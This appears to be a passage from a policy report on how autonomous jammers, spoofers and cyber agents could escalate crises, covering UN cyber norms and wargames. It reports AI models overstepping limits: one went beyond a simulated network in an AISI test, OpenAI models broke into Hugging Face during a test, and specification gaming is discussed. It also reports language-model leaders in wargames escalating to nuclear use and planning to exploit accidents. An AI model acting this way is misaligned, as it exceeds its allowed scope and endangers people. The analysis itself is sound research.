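Suppose two states let software respond to interference. One side's jammer reacts to a radar, the other side's system classifies the jamming as hostile and responds with something stronger, and the first side's system responds in turn, all before an officer has read the first alert. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, list volatile encounters between uncrewed aircraft or submarines and automatic responses to cyber attacks among the ways a state could in effect let a machine start a war.

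CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists "flash wars" among the dangers that writers on military AI expect. The term, which Scharre helped to popularise, comes from the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, an investment company's program began to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its target rate was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to each other, which raised the volume and so made the first program sell faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%. It regained much of the loss within half an hour, after an automatic rule paused futures trading for five seconds.

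The analogy fits because each program followed a rule that made sense on its own, and the damage came from the programs reacting to one another. But it understates the danger, because nobody can pause two hostile air forces or undo a missile strike, whereas a futures exchange can pause every trader at once, and the stock exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

But trading programs can also repeat their actions thousands of times a minute at almost no cost, and most weapons cannot. Missiles take minutes to arrive, and launchers run out of them. Two jammers that react to each other soon reach the limits of their transmitters, leaving two radars blinded. The exchange can go further only if somebody has connected the jamming alarm to a weapon. Cyber agents are more like trading programs, since they act within seconds and are easy to copy.

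Armed forces do have reasons to make that connection. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) warns that shrinking reaction times could make a person in or on the loop a liability, and gives the example of Phalanx, a gun that US warships use as a last defence against missiles. But a government usually has much longer to respond to a jammed radar than the seconds a ship has to stop a missile, so it can leave that decision to a person.

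### Scope

A system can also cause a crisis by going beyond the target it was given. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a 2025 report by a Harvard study group, describes two ways this happens. A system may respond oddly when the real world differs from its training data, or it may engage in "specification gaming", meeting the letter of its objective without achieving what its designers wanted. For example, a jammer that is rewarded whenever a radar loses track of its aircraft might learn that jamming the radar's link to headquarters works better than jamming the radar, and so disrupt any other traffic the link carries.

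Spillover from malware is particularly hard to predict. Acton points out that geography limits the damage from a bomb, and planners can estimate the chance of a miss. The effects of malware depend on connections between networks, which the attacker only partly knows, and the attacker usually cannot test the malware on the real target. A cyber agent can map those connections as it operates, but then software also decides how to act on them. The AISI test in which a model went beyond its simulated network is the best evidence that such decisions can go wrong.

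People also exceed their orders. *Accidents and Escalation in a Cyber Age* (Szarejko and Arquilla, 2021) cites the argument that Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931 was an unauthorised attack. Autonomy may sometimes reduce the risk of unauthorised action, because a jammer has no political ambitions and its makers can physically prevent it from transmitting on certain frequencies. But a software flaw could cause unauthorised action in more places than one ambitious officer could, because every copy of the system has the same flaw.

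### Signals

Governments in a crisis treat each other's military moves as messages. If an autonomous jammer starts up near a border, the neighbour can't tell whether someone ordered it or the software malfunctioned. The neighbour may take a malfunction for a threat, or dismiss a real warning as a malfunction. If the jamming is later stopped as a concession, the neighbour may not recognise it as one.

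Autonomous systems could also misread a situation. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an autonomous border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire.

An episode from 1998 shows how readily people blame an enemy for an ambiguous event. According to Acton, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. The White House official Richard Clarke later said the government had "assumed" that Iraq was responsible, but the intruders were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Acton adds that a state might blame an enemy even for the failure of an ageing component, especially if the operators would otherwise be held responsible.

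A government can telephone another to explain that its system started jamming without an order, but a government that had ordered the jamming could easily say the same and would do so. Whether the other side believes the explanation therefore depends on what it already thinks.

### Entanglement

Entanglement extends beyond computer networks to radars, satellites and communication links. In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) calls a non-nuclear attack on a shared system an "incidental attack" if the attacker only wants an advantage in the conventional war. He thinks these attacks are becoming more likely and more dangerous because non-nuclear weapons can reach more of these systems, the United States relies more on shared ones and keeps fewer spares, and American, Chinese and Russian doctrines all envisage attacking them.

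Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, describes three ways an incidental attack could lead towards nuclear war:

- In crisis instability, the victim fears that it is about to lose its nuclear weapons and feels pressure to use them first.
- In "misinterpreted warning", the victim is confident that its weapons would survive, but thinks the attack on its sensors is preparation for a nuclear strike.
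- The "damage-limitation window" concerns a state that plans to destroy some of its enemy's nuclear weapons before they launch. If it is losing the sensors it needs for this, it may feel that it has to act soon. Acton doubts that such an operation would work against Russia or China, but leaders might still not want to give up the option.

A jammer can measure a radar's frequency and pulse length, but the signal doesn't show who uses the radar's data. A human planner can ask an intelligence analyst, while autonomous software has to rely on a list that someone has already made. Making such a list is easy for the huge fixed radars that watch for intercontinental missiles, because anyone can find their positions on satellite images. It is much harder for satellite links and for smaller radars that pass data to several users.

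Recent attacks on early-warning radars have tested the theory. The Arms Control Association reports that a drone attack damaged a Russian radar at Armavir on 22 May 2024. Ukraine apparently also attacked a second one at Orsk, without success. Russia's published doctrine allows a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear command system, but two weeks later Russia had not visibly responded. In 2026, Iran damaged a large American-made early-warning radar in Qatar, during a war that also stayed non-nuclear. TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* dates the damage to the first day of the war, and The Aviationist (2026) describes close-range photographs of it.

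These cases are evidence against the idea that any attack on a warning radar brings nuclear war close. But they are weak evidence about conflict between two nuclear powers, because neither Ukraine nor Iran has nuclear weapons, so neither could have been preparing a nuclear strike. Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, worried that Moscow might think Washington had ordered the attack on Armavir. Even if it did, he thought nuclear use unlikely and expected that a frightened Russia would more probably issue threats or raise its alert level. TWZ describes a slower danger, which is that a state with fewer radars has fewer ways to check whether a warning is false.

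### Use

Armed forces may use machines more often if they are cheap and put no crew at risk. The Belfer Center group shares Heyns's worry that this could lower the threshold for conflict. For jamming and cyber operations, autonomy also removes a shortage of skilled people. Armed forces have few electronic warfare officers and few good hackers, but a cyber agent's successful run against AISI's hardest network typically cost a few hundred dollars at most.

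The total risk of escalation is roughly the number of operations multiplied by the risk of each one. If automation halves the risk per mission but commanders fly five times as many missions, the total rises to two and a half times its original level. Jamming around the Baltic has already grown quickly, and that growth did not require autonomy.

This mechanism depends on the new operations adding to the old ones. If they replace air strikes, the total danger may fall. In Schneider's wargames on nuclear command, however, teams often combined the cyber option with air strikes or special forces.

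### One crisis from start to finish

In a hypothetical crisis, two nuclear-armed states, Westland and Eastland, are in dispute over an island. Westland sends patrol aircraft along Eastland's coast with an uncrewed jammer, System B, which is set to protect them from any radar that tracks them. Eastland's coastal radar detects aircraft, but it also sends data to the country's nuclear warning centre.

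| Time | What happens | Human decision that could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks before | Planners load a list of radars that the jammer must leave alone. The coastal radar is missing because it joined the warning network only last year. | 1. Planners consult nuclear specialists, or permit only named radars. |
| 02:00 | A commander launches the patrol with the jammer switched on. | 2. The commander chooses a route further from the coast. |
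| 02:40 | The radar tracks the patrol. The jammer classifies it as a threat and transmits within a second. | None. The software makes this choice. |
| 02:41 | The radar's crew changes frequency. The jammer follows and raises its power. | 3. A supervisor notices and switches it off. |
| 02:45 | Eastland's warning centre loses coverage of one sector as Westland's aircraft approach. | 4. Duty officers check other sensors and report jamming, not an attack. |
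| 02:55 | Eastland's leaders fear a first strike and order mobile missiles to leave their bases. | 5. They call Westland before they move anything. |
| 03:20 | Westland's satellites detect the missiles. Its leaders know nothing of the jamming and suspect that Eastland is preparing to launch. | 6. They ask what their own forces have done in the last hour. |
| 03:40 | Westland's generals propose a conventional strike on the launchers. | 7. The leaders refuse. |

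Autonomy removed only one human decision, and seven remain. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each of the seven has a four-in-five chance of stopping the chain of escalation, independently of the others. All seven would fail to stop it in about one in 78,000 such incidents. Requiring an eighth person to approve jamming each radar before the jammer transmitted would reduce that to about one in 390,000.

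But the decisions are not independent, because everyone after 02:45 has the same incomplete information. If fear and haste reduce each person's chance of stopping the chain to one in two, all seven will fail to stop it in one incident out of 128. So a factor that worsens every later decision matters far more than the one decision the software took over.

Autonomy could make those later decisions worse because Westland's leaders might not know what had alarmed Eastland. If an officer had chosen the radar, somebody in Westland would know at 03:20. With the autonomous jammer, the explanation may be in a log file on an aircraft that has not landed yet. An automatic message to headquarters whenever the jammer engages a new radar would fix much of this, but the transmission might reveal the aircraft's position.

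The chain is easiest to stop at the beginning. Acton recommends making a senior official responsible for raising awareness of entanglement across military planning, which could have put the coastal radar on the list. The crisis also depends on some bad luck, since losing one radar would hardly affect a warning centre with overlapping sensors.

### Wargames with autonomous forces and AI leaders

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports on a wargame in which all sides had AI and autonomous systems. China was the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. Players chose how much autonomy to give their systems, and used higher or lower settings to signal resolve. The speed of the systems led to inadvertent escalation. Yuna Huh Wong, who led the RAND team, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020)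 that the machines had "escalated in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage".

The report also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. RAND called the study exploratory, and its scenario specified machines that act fast. The game therefore shows how such a crisis might unfold, but it is weak evidence of how likely one is.

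In later experiments, in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, including Schneider, had language models lead eight fictional countries over 14 turns, starting from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyber attack. Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* lists the five models as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2 and Llama-2 Chat. The models tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict, and sometimes used nuclear weapons. All five are now long out of date, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

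Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Newer models have since overtaken all three. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could be different. They had about 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

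GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

The simulation's rule about accidents is the part most relevant to signals. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that had acted knew it was an accident. This happened in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war this way, after choosing actions that were already extreme. Some models planned to exploit their own accidents, reasoning that the opponent would now think them reckless. Payne's instructions gave the leaders personalities, one of them tolerant of risk, which may have encouraged this.

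AI can be more aggressive or more cautious than human decision-makers. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than human experts in a crisis between the United States and China. But in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a wargame about Taiwan, the team that relied on AI was more cautious than the human team. China invaded Taiwan in the game against the AI team and backed down against the human team, which had sent escorted ships through its blockade. This shows that a side relying on a cautious AI can still end up in a war, though each team played only one game, so the difference in outcomes could easily be chance.

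The language-model experiments test AI as an adviser or decision-maker, not as a jammer or cyber agent. Jammers and cyber agents choose signals or steps in a network and never have to choose between concession and nuclear war. RAND's game is more relevant because it involved autonomous forces, but its findings aren't specific to jamming or hacking.

### What cheap access does to cyber restraint

Borghard and Lonergan attribute restraint in cyberspace partly to the time it takes to gain access and the risk that using a flaw will reveal it. Both reasons are weaker when AI agents carry out the attack. But defenders can use the same models to find and close flaws, so it is unclear which side gains. Another reason for restraint, uncertainty about an attack's effects, mostly still applies, since even a fast agent cannot rehearse the shutdown of a foreign air-defence network or see everything that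 depends on it.

Victims would still have few suitable physical responses, but agents make it easier to reply in kind. Preparing a reply once took months, which gave the victim time to calm down. With agents, a reply might come the same night. Such quick exchanges could stay within computer networks, but they would test the pattern of restraint much harder than the incidents of 2000 to 2016 did.

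More intrusions also give governments more chances to mistake spying for sabotage. A government that discovers twenty intrusions in its networks during a crisis will find it harder to assume that all of them are for spying.

Easy access to enemy networks also has a calming effect, because it weakens the escalation inversion that Healey and Jervis describe. A commander who can regain access to a network in a day loses less by waiting, as long as the network stays reachable.

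### How autonomy might calm a crisis

The strongest argument that autonomy reduces the risk of escalation is that machines can be lost without anyone dying. Iran's shooting down of an American drone in 2019, for instance, did not lead to air strikes. RAND's designers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. In their game, however, people eventually died, and Wong said that the first deaths "really raised the temperature". Jamming a radar can also avoid deaths, but not if it causes an airliner to crash.

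Machines may also follow rules more consistently than people, since a jammer does not panic or get tired. This argument is good for fixed limits, such as forbidden frequencies, but poor for the learned habits of language models, as GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines suggests. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that the most stabilising use of AI is to help leaders explore how a crisis might escalate, while people still make the decisions.

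Deniability may also help limit escalation. *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* notes that most cyber operations so far have been deniable and have stayed below the threshold of armed conflict. Autonomy provides another excuse, since a government can blame the software and its opponent can accept this without looking weak. Azerbaijan and Russia settled their dispute over flight 8243 with similar language about an "unintended" use of air defences. But if a state blames a malfunction every time its jamming serves its interests, others will soon stop believing it, even when the malfunction is real.

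## Do the UN talks on cyber security cover autonomous cyber operations?

Governments that want to keep hacking out of the weapons talks in Geneva can point to a second set of UN talks, in New York. Russia brought cyber security to the General Assembly in 1998. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* counts six groups of governmental experts since 2004 and two larger working groups. The second working group, the Open-ended Working Group (OEWG), finished in July 2025, and a permanent forum called the Global Mechanism took over in 2026.

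An operation by System D, the cyber agent in the four test cases, is clearly within the scope of these talks, but it is much less clear whether the talks limit how much of the operation may be automated.

### What states have agreed

States agree that international law, including the UN Charter, applies to what they do in computer networks. They have also accepted eleven voluntary norms of responsible behaviour, which government experts drafted in 2015. They have since added confidence-building measures, such as a directory of contact points, and capacity-building, which means training and equipment for states that lack them.

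In the final report of the UN OEWG, states reaffirmed that the norms are not meant to restrict anything that international law otherwise permits. So if an army may lawfully disable an enemy's air-defence network in wartime, the norms do not call for it to refrain or to keep a person involved.

### Do the norms still work when software picks the target?

The experts of 2015 wrote for operations that people direct. Five of their norms bear on System D, and autonomy affects them unevenly.

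Under norm (f), a state should not, in breach of its obligations under international law, conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that "intentionally damages" critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs its service to the public. Suppose System D finds that the air-defence network draws its power from a civilian substation, and shuts the substation down. Nobody ordered that, so the government could argue that the damage was not intentional. Its critics could answer that "intentionally" does not apply to "otherwise impairs". The wording allows either reading, so the norm is least clear in a case that autonomy makes more likely.

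The norm also gives the intended target little protection. An air-defence network serves the armed forces rather than the public, unless its radars also guide airliners. Each state decides which infrastructure it regards as critical, and governments have good reasons to keep such lists secret, so an agent may have no list to check its target against.

Under norm (c), states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts. Switzerland's delegate pointed out on 20 July 2026 that intruders often work through rented servers and hijacked household devices in third countries, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). An agent can choose such a route by itself. On paper, the norm still applies, because the third country's duty does not depend on who or what chose the target. But the duty begins only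 once that country knows about the activity, and an agent that crosses three countries in an hour may have finished by then, so the norm is more useful against a campaign that lasts for months.

Norm (h) applies better to autonomous operations. Under it, a state should respond to appropriate requests for help from another state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, and the victim needs the same help whether a person or a program carries out the attack.

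Under norm (b), states should consider all relevant information after an incident, including the wider context and the difficulty of establishing who was responsible. Although this is among the easiest of the eleven norms to forget under pressure, it may be the most valuable for limiting escalation, because a government that follows it will ask whether an intrusion was an accident before it retaliates.

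Under norm (k), states should not harm the systems of other countries' computer emergency response teams, which repair the damage after an attack. A planner can build this limit into an autonomous cyber system by preventing it from targeting those teams' known addresses, much as a jammer's makers can prevent it from jamming distress frequencies.

Autonomy therefore causes the most trouble for norms that depend on a state of mind, which use words such as "intentionally" and "knowingly". A government still could not escape all responsibility by blaming its software. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do even when soldiers exceed their orders, and there is no obvious reason to hold it less responsible for what its software does.

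### A directory for telling others about a mistake

In the directory of contact points, which opened on 9 May 2024, governments name officials whom others can contact about a cyber incident. The UN secretariat tests the list every six months with a "ping", and the OEWG's chair ran a simulation exercise over four days in March 2025. A government that discovered its autonomous agent had entered a foreign hospital's network by mistake could use the directory to warn that country's officials.

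Nothing obliges a state to report a malfunction of its own system, and the eight voluntary confidence-building measures that states adopted in 2024 do not include such reporting. The UN directory of national contact points also depends on goodwill between states, which is often missing. In July 2026 Russia's delegate complained that governments accusing Russia of cyber attacks had not used the directory. Germany's delegate replied that Germany had protested to Russia directly.

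### AI in the OEWG's final report

The final report of July 2025 deals with AI mainly in paragraph 26. States noted that technologies are "neutral in and of themselves" and that AI and quantum computing could create "both vulnerabilities as well as security solutions". They also noted that AI models had "reduced barriers to entry for the undertaking of malicious ICT activities", including through AI-generated malware and deepfakes. (ICT, short for information and communications technologies, is the UN's usual term for "cyber".) They stressed the need to keep AI systems and their training data safe and secure.

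Military use comes up earlier, in paragraph 15, where states recalled that some of them are building up cyber capabilities for their armed forces and that the use of such capabilities in wars between states is becoming more likely. That paragraph does not mention AI. The AI paragraph is about making hacking easier for more people and does not link AI to military use. Neither paragraph mentions autonomy or human control.

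The text mentions escalation, but not in connection with AI. Paragraph 25 includes a warning that the spread of intrusion tools "could contribute to unintentional escalation", and in paragraph 34 states accepted that damage to critical infrastructure "can be escalatory". The forum has therefore recognised the danger that worries critics of the lethality rule, but has not considered whether autonomy makes it worse.

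This wording was a compromise. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* reports that negotiators shortened the paragraph on AI and quantum computing. Indonesia, Singapore, Colombia, the African Group and others wanted attention to the risks, while the United States and Israel warned that too much focus on risks would overshadow the opportunities. Cuba and Nicaragua denied that technologies are neutral.

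Negotiators also argued about whether to promote the use of cyber technology for "exclusively peaceful purposes". China, Cuba, Indonesia, Iran and Pakistan wanted to keep the phrase, fearing that dropping it would legitimise force in cyberspace. The United States, Italy, Brazil and El Salvador replied that armies already use these tools, so it made more sense to insist that they follow the law. The final text keeps "peaceful" and drops "exclusively". This disagreement makes a standard of human control harder to write, because a rule on how armies should supervise their cyber agents implies that they may have them.

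### How the subject grew

*Existing and potential threats* (Persi Paoli, Rafiq and Igwe, 2026), a chapter of UNIDIR's study of the OEWG, divides the group's work into four cycles. In the first, delegates mostly spoke of AI as something for the future. In the second, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they discussed how language models might help criminals and spread false information. El Salvador, Germany, Czechia, Japan and France also raised the threat of autonomous decision-making.

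China, Russia and a like-minded group for which Nicaragua spoke objected to the idea, saying the OEWG was straying into the work of other UN bodies. The third cycle coincided with national elections in more than 70 countries, and disinformation took up much of the debate on threats. By the fourth cycle, according to Persi Paoli and colleagues, delegations had largely stopped presenting AI as a "threat multiplier" and described it as a neutral technology with good and bad uses. The AI paragraph of the final report omits autonomous decision-making.

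The UNIDIR chapter also describes delegates' habit of discussing an attack's effects, such as hospitals without records or cities without power, when they could not agree on who had carried it out or whether it was a crime or an act of state. This habit could help because it covers autonomous operations too. A blackout is the same whether a person or an agent chose the substation. But a discussion limited to effects also gives delegates no reason to ask how that choice was made.

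### The Global Mechanism's first year

The new forum is permanent and decides by consensus. It holds a plenary meeting each year and a review conference every five years, and two smaller thematic groups meet in between. On 30 March 2026 members elected its first chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026). They could not yet agree on an agenda. Iran and Russia asked for changes to make it match the mandate more exactly, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*.

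On 20 July, at the start of the first full plenary, members adopted an agenda with five headings: threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and capacity-building. According to UNIDIR's *GM summaries*, the first of the two thematic groups, led by Australia and Egypt, deals with emerging threats and the effects of new technology on critical infrastructure. The second, led by Malaysia and the Netherlands, deals with the basic capacities states need to protect that infrastructure. ThreatCluster's *Launch of Global Mechanism on ICTs for International Security* (2026) lists their first meetings for 7 to 11 December.

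Cyber agents would fit easily into the first group's subject if the concern is what they might do to a power grid. An agent that attacks only military networks would fit less well.

Several delegates spoke about autonomy in the July debates, for which the United Nations has published automatic transcripts. The Dutch delegate said the rise of "agentic AI" was speeding up the threat. Greece mentioned "autonomous cyber tools", and Canada said the newest models could find flaws by themselves and run attacks in several stages. In almost every case, the speaker had criminals, hostile states or "malicious actors" in mind.

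Another UN body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has looked at agents more closely. It devoted its first thematic brief to them in September 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, as saying that losing control of an AI system takes a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had come together in a real system. The same could happen in a military system, but the General Assembly set up the panel to study only non-military AI.

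### Where governments stand

Russia is among the states that want a treaty. It has pressed for binding rules for years and did so again in July, according to namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Its delegate also complained of a "militarization of the private sector", in which large technology companies, including AI developers, pose as neutral while working for armed forces and intelligence agencies. This complaint is about who supplies military AI, so it would apply equally if a person approved every step.

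Cuba also wants a treaty and an end to the militarisation of cyberspace. Its delegate listed "preventive" cyber attacks and doctrines that accept force as a reply to a cyber attack among the threats. Both risk escalation, and a ban on all military hacking would cover cyber agents, but Cuba did not single out autonomy. Some of the governments that most want binding rules also belonged to the group that objected when others brought AI into the OEWG, so they have not been obvious candidates to propose a rule on agents.

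The United States and the EU prefer to rely on existing law and norms. The United States said that the Mechanism was "not a vehicle for new legally binding agreements" and would succeed by building on the existing consensus, "not by searching for gaps that do not exist". Its statement on threats did not mention AI. The EU described cyber tools as fully integrated instruments of war. Separately, it described AI models that exploit newly found flaws almost at once, but it did not discuss what happens when an army uses such a model.

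Australia came closer to the subject when its delegate warned that AI could help malicious actors choose targets for physical strikes, and added that states' own cyber capabilities must comply with humanitarian law. Switzerland came closest, because it spoke of "autonomous cyber operations" and wanted the forum to consider how states can use AI responsibly. It then argued that no new norms were necessary, because the existing ones were not written for any particular technology.

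In July 2025 China called for a balance between norms and international law. It also objected to a paragraph on commercial hacking tools that, in its view, ignored states as the major source of threat. A year later, in a statement on the organisation of work, its delegate said the chair should not choose topics for the first thematic group by how popular they seem, since that would turn consensus into a kind of vote. These arguments concern mandate and method, not AI-run operations by armed forces. But under China's reading of consensus, a single government could keep military cyber agents off the group's list.

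Many of the Global South states that raised AI worry mainly about being left behind. Algeria warned of a "security divide" if a few actors hold the most capable AI while other countries lack the means to defend themselves. Singapore said AI was fundamentally changing cyber operations through speed, scale and ease of access. Vanuatu feared fabricated evacuation notices during a cyclone. These states treat AI as a danger to a country's security in general. El Salvador, which raised autonomous decision-making in 2023, now holds the chair and has to stay neutral.

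In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, Brazil proposed wording that would keep non-kinetic systems out of the description of those weapons. In the New York talks on cyber security, it asked for deeper discussion of AI and for technology-neutral recommendations. The two positions are consistent if the cyber talks take up what the weapons talks leave out. But the military use of AI that Brazil's delegate singled out was disinformation in armed conflict, and the delegate did not mention autonomous hacking.

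Türkiye, which belongs to none of these camps, made the most concrete proposals. They include voluntary norms for developing and deploying high-capacity AI models, limits on access to the most sensitive capabilities and a structured way to share information about AI-enabled incidents. The proposals are aimed mainly at developers, criminals and terrorists, but the information sharing would also be useful for military agents if governments were willing to report their own incidents.

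None of these delegations said how far a state may let software choose its targets in another country's networks.

### Is this the right forum?

There is a good case for dealing with cyber operations only in the Global Mechanism. Every UN member belongs to it, while many have never joined the CCW. Its delegates know how networks fail and whom to contact when they do. Estonia accepted that the forum should not negotiate rules on AI governance, but thought it should deal with AI where AI affects cyber threats. New Zealand and Israel warned against duplicating other UN work. If two forums defined a cyber attack differently, governments would choose whichever definition suited them.

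Switzerland's point about technology deserves the most weight. If a norm forbids an outcome, a government cannot avoid it by handing the job to a software agent, and diplomats do not have to rewrite the norm whenever the software improves. They could spend years defining "autonomous cyber operation" and find the definition out of date by the time they adopted it.

But under norms about outcomes, a careful government looks the same as a reckless one until something goes wrong. Suppose two states each send an agent against the same military network. One restricts its agent to a list of addresses, requires an officer's approval for each new machine and cuts the connection after six hours. The other gives its agent a one-sentence instruction and leaves it unsupervised. If neither agent harms anything civilian, both governments have followed the eleven norms equally well. The difference would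 matter under the draft rules in Geneva, which call for limits on duration, area and types of target and for a way to switch the system off, but those rules probably don't apply to hacking.

Penalties for bad outcomes encourage care beforehand when courts can establish who caused the harm and make them pay, as with drivers' liability for accidents. A reckless government has little to fear from the UN norms, because they are voluntary, the operations are secret and the accused usually deny everything.

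The worry about duplication is also less convincing because no other forum is doing the work. Switzerland said the Mechanism should not duplicate the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but the General Assembly restricted that dialogue, like the scientific panel, to non-military AI. States can discuss cyber agents in the Assembly's exchanges on military AI, but they cannot adopt rules there. Each forum has a sensible reason for leaving the subject to another, and so far none has set a standard for it.

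International law and diplomacy do address System D's operations, but no agreed international rule sets how much control people must keep over it. The claim that no other body of rules covers these systems is therefore right about System D only if it refers to human control.

### Who deals with electronic warfare?

These talks cover systems B and C, the jammer and the spoofer, much less. In July 2026 Iran's delegate accused the United States and Israel of interfering with communications and satellite navigation "through jamming and GPS spoofing", as part of attacks that also included more than 100 cyber attacks a day in February. This was a rare mention of electronic warfare in this forum. But the delegate did not include jamming among the threats the Mechanism should take up, which included false-flag operations and monopoly in internet governance. In reply, Israel defended the military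 campaigns as lawful and did not discuss jamming.

Paragraph 19 of the OEWG's final report might cover some jamming. In it, states stressed the need to protect undersea cables and "orbit communication networks" from malicious activity that could disrupt telecommunications. Jamming a communications satellite might fit that description, but sending a false navigation signal near an airport fits it poorly, and jamming an air-defence radar does not fit it.

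Two other UN agencies deal with radio interference. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) leaves military radio installations largely free of its rules, and the International Civil Aviation Organization acts when interference endangers airliners. A government that used System C could get into trouble with both. No forum deals specifically with System B as long as it disturbs only military radars. States at the weapons talks may not regard it as a weapon, it hardly comes up in the cyber talks, and the ITU mostly exempts it.

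## How could the rules be drawn other than by lethality?

System B, the uncrewed jammer, poses an old problem for rule-makers. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union signed several agreements about acts that blind, dazzle or alarm the other side without killing anyone. The drafters considered what an act was directed at, where it took place and how it would look to the other side, not whether it was lethal or whether a machine had chosen it.

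### What earlier agreements forbid

The CCW already bans a weapon that does not kill. Its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. There is no confirmed case of an army using one in war since then, but few such weapons existed in 1995, so armies gave up little. The protocol does not cover blinding that is a side effect of lawful laser use, including the use of lasers against optical equipment. It shows that the CCW can regulate non-lethal weapons, but anyone who wants to keep jammers out of the rules can also cite it, because it leaves sensors open to attack.

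Warships can cause a crisis with gestures alone. The 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea forbids crews to simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or to shine searchlights at their bridges. An aimed gun hurts nobody, but the captain who sees it can't know whether a shot will follow. A radar crew that suddenly loses its picture is in much the same position. Dangerous encounters became rarer in the few years after the agreement, and the two navies met regularly to review each other's complaints. But in 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in a dispute over the right of passage.

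The two arms agreements of 1972, one on missile defences and one on offensive missiles, protected a class of targets. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", chiefly the satellites used to count missiles. The promise covered jamming and dazzling as well as destruction, and both sides largely kept it. In late 1975 an intense infrared source in the Soviet Union repeatedly dazzled American satellites. Some people suspected a laser, but the Pentagon concluded that the cause was gas pipeline fires. The promise lasted only as long as the treaties that contained it. Later treaties repeated it, but New START, the last of them to limit the two countries' strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

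A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which has no expiry date, requires each to notify the other at once if it detects "signs of interference" with its missile warning systems or related communications that could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement does not forbid the interference itself. Little is public about how often either side has given such notice, so it is hard to tell whether the duty has ever mattered.

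A 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities comes closest to a rule on System B and on System D, the cyber agent. It applies in peacetime, when American and Soviet forces operate near each other. Each side must try to prevent its forces from using lasers, or interfering with the other's command networks, in ways that could injure people or damage equipment. The agreement defines interference as anything that hampers, interrupts or limits the systems carrying signals and information to the forces. That definition is broad enough to cover malware, which the drafters probably did not have in mind. A side that detects interference may alert the other, which must end it quickly if it finds that its own forces are responsible. But the condition about injury or damage would exclude a lot of jamming. There is also little to learn from the agreement's record, because the Soviet Union collapsed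 less than two years after the agreement took effect.

The ITU's Radio Regulations also set worldwide rules on radio interference. They forbid "false or misleading signals", which describes spoofing, and harmful interference, which includes anything that endangers a navigation or safety service. A partial exemption for military radio removes much of this protection. A state that suffers interference complains first to the state where the transmitter is. It can then go to the ITU's Radio Regulations Board, which can ask the offender to stop but cannot punish it. In 2010 the board urged Iran to stop jamming broadcasts from European satellites, but Iranian jamming was still a problem two years later. The rules work well among civilian operators because they all need clean frequencies, but they do little to stop a government that interferes on purpose.

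A rule on software would be harder to verify than the agreement on incidents at sea. An American captain could see that a Soviet ship's guns were pointing at him without inspecting the ship.

### Four ways to set the scope

New rules could base their scope on an action's effect or target, the system's function, or the situation.

A rule by effect might read: "States must keep under close human supervision any autonomous system that could foreseeably kill or seriously injure people, or cut off an essential civilian service, directly or indirectly." It would cover System A, the loitering munition, because of its warhead, and System C, the spoofer, wherever airliners or ships are in range. It would cover the jammer and the cyber agent only where civilians depend on the radar or the network. Investigators can often establish what harm a system did, but seldom what a commander foresaw. More seriously,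 the rule would miss a system that blanks a warning radar for ten minutes, which may harm nobody but could start a war. Adding "or create a serious risk of war" would cover that case on paper, but would leave every government to judge its own conduct.

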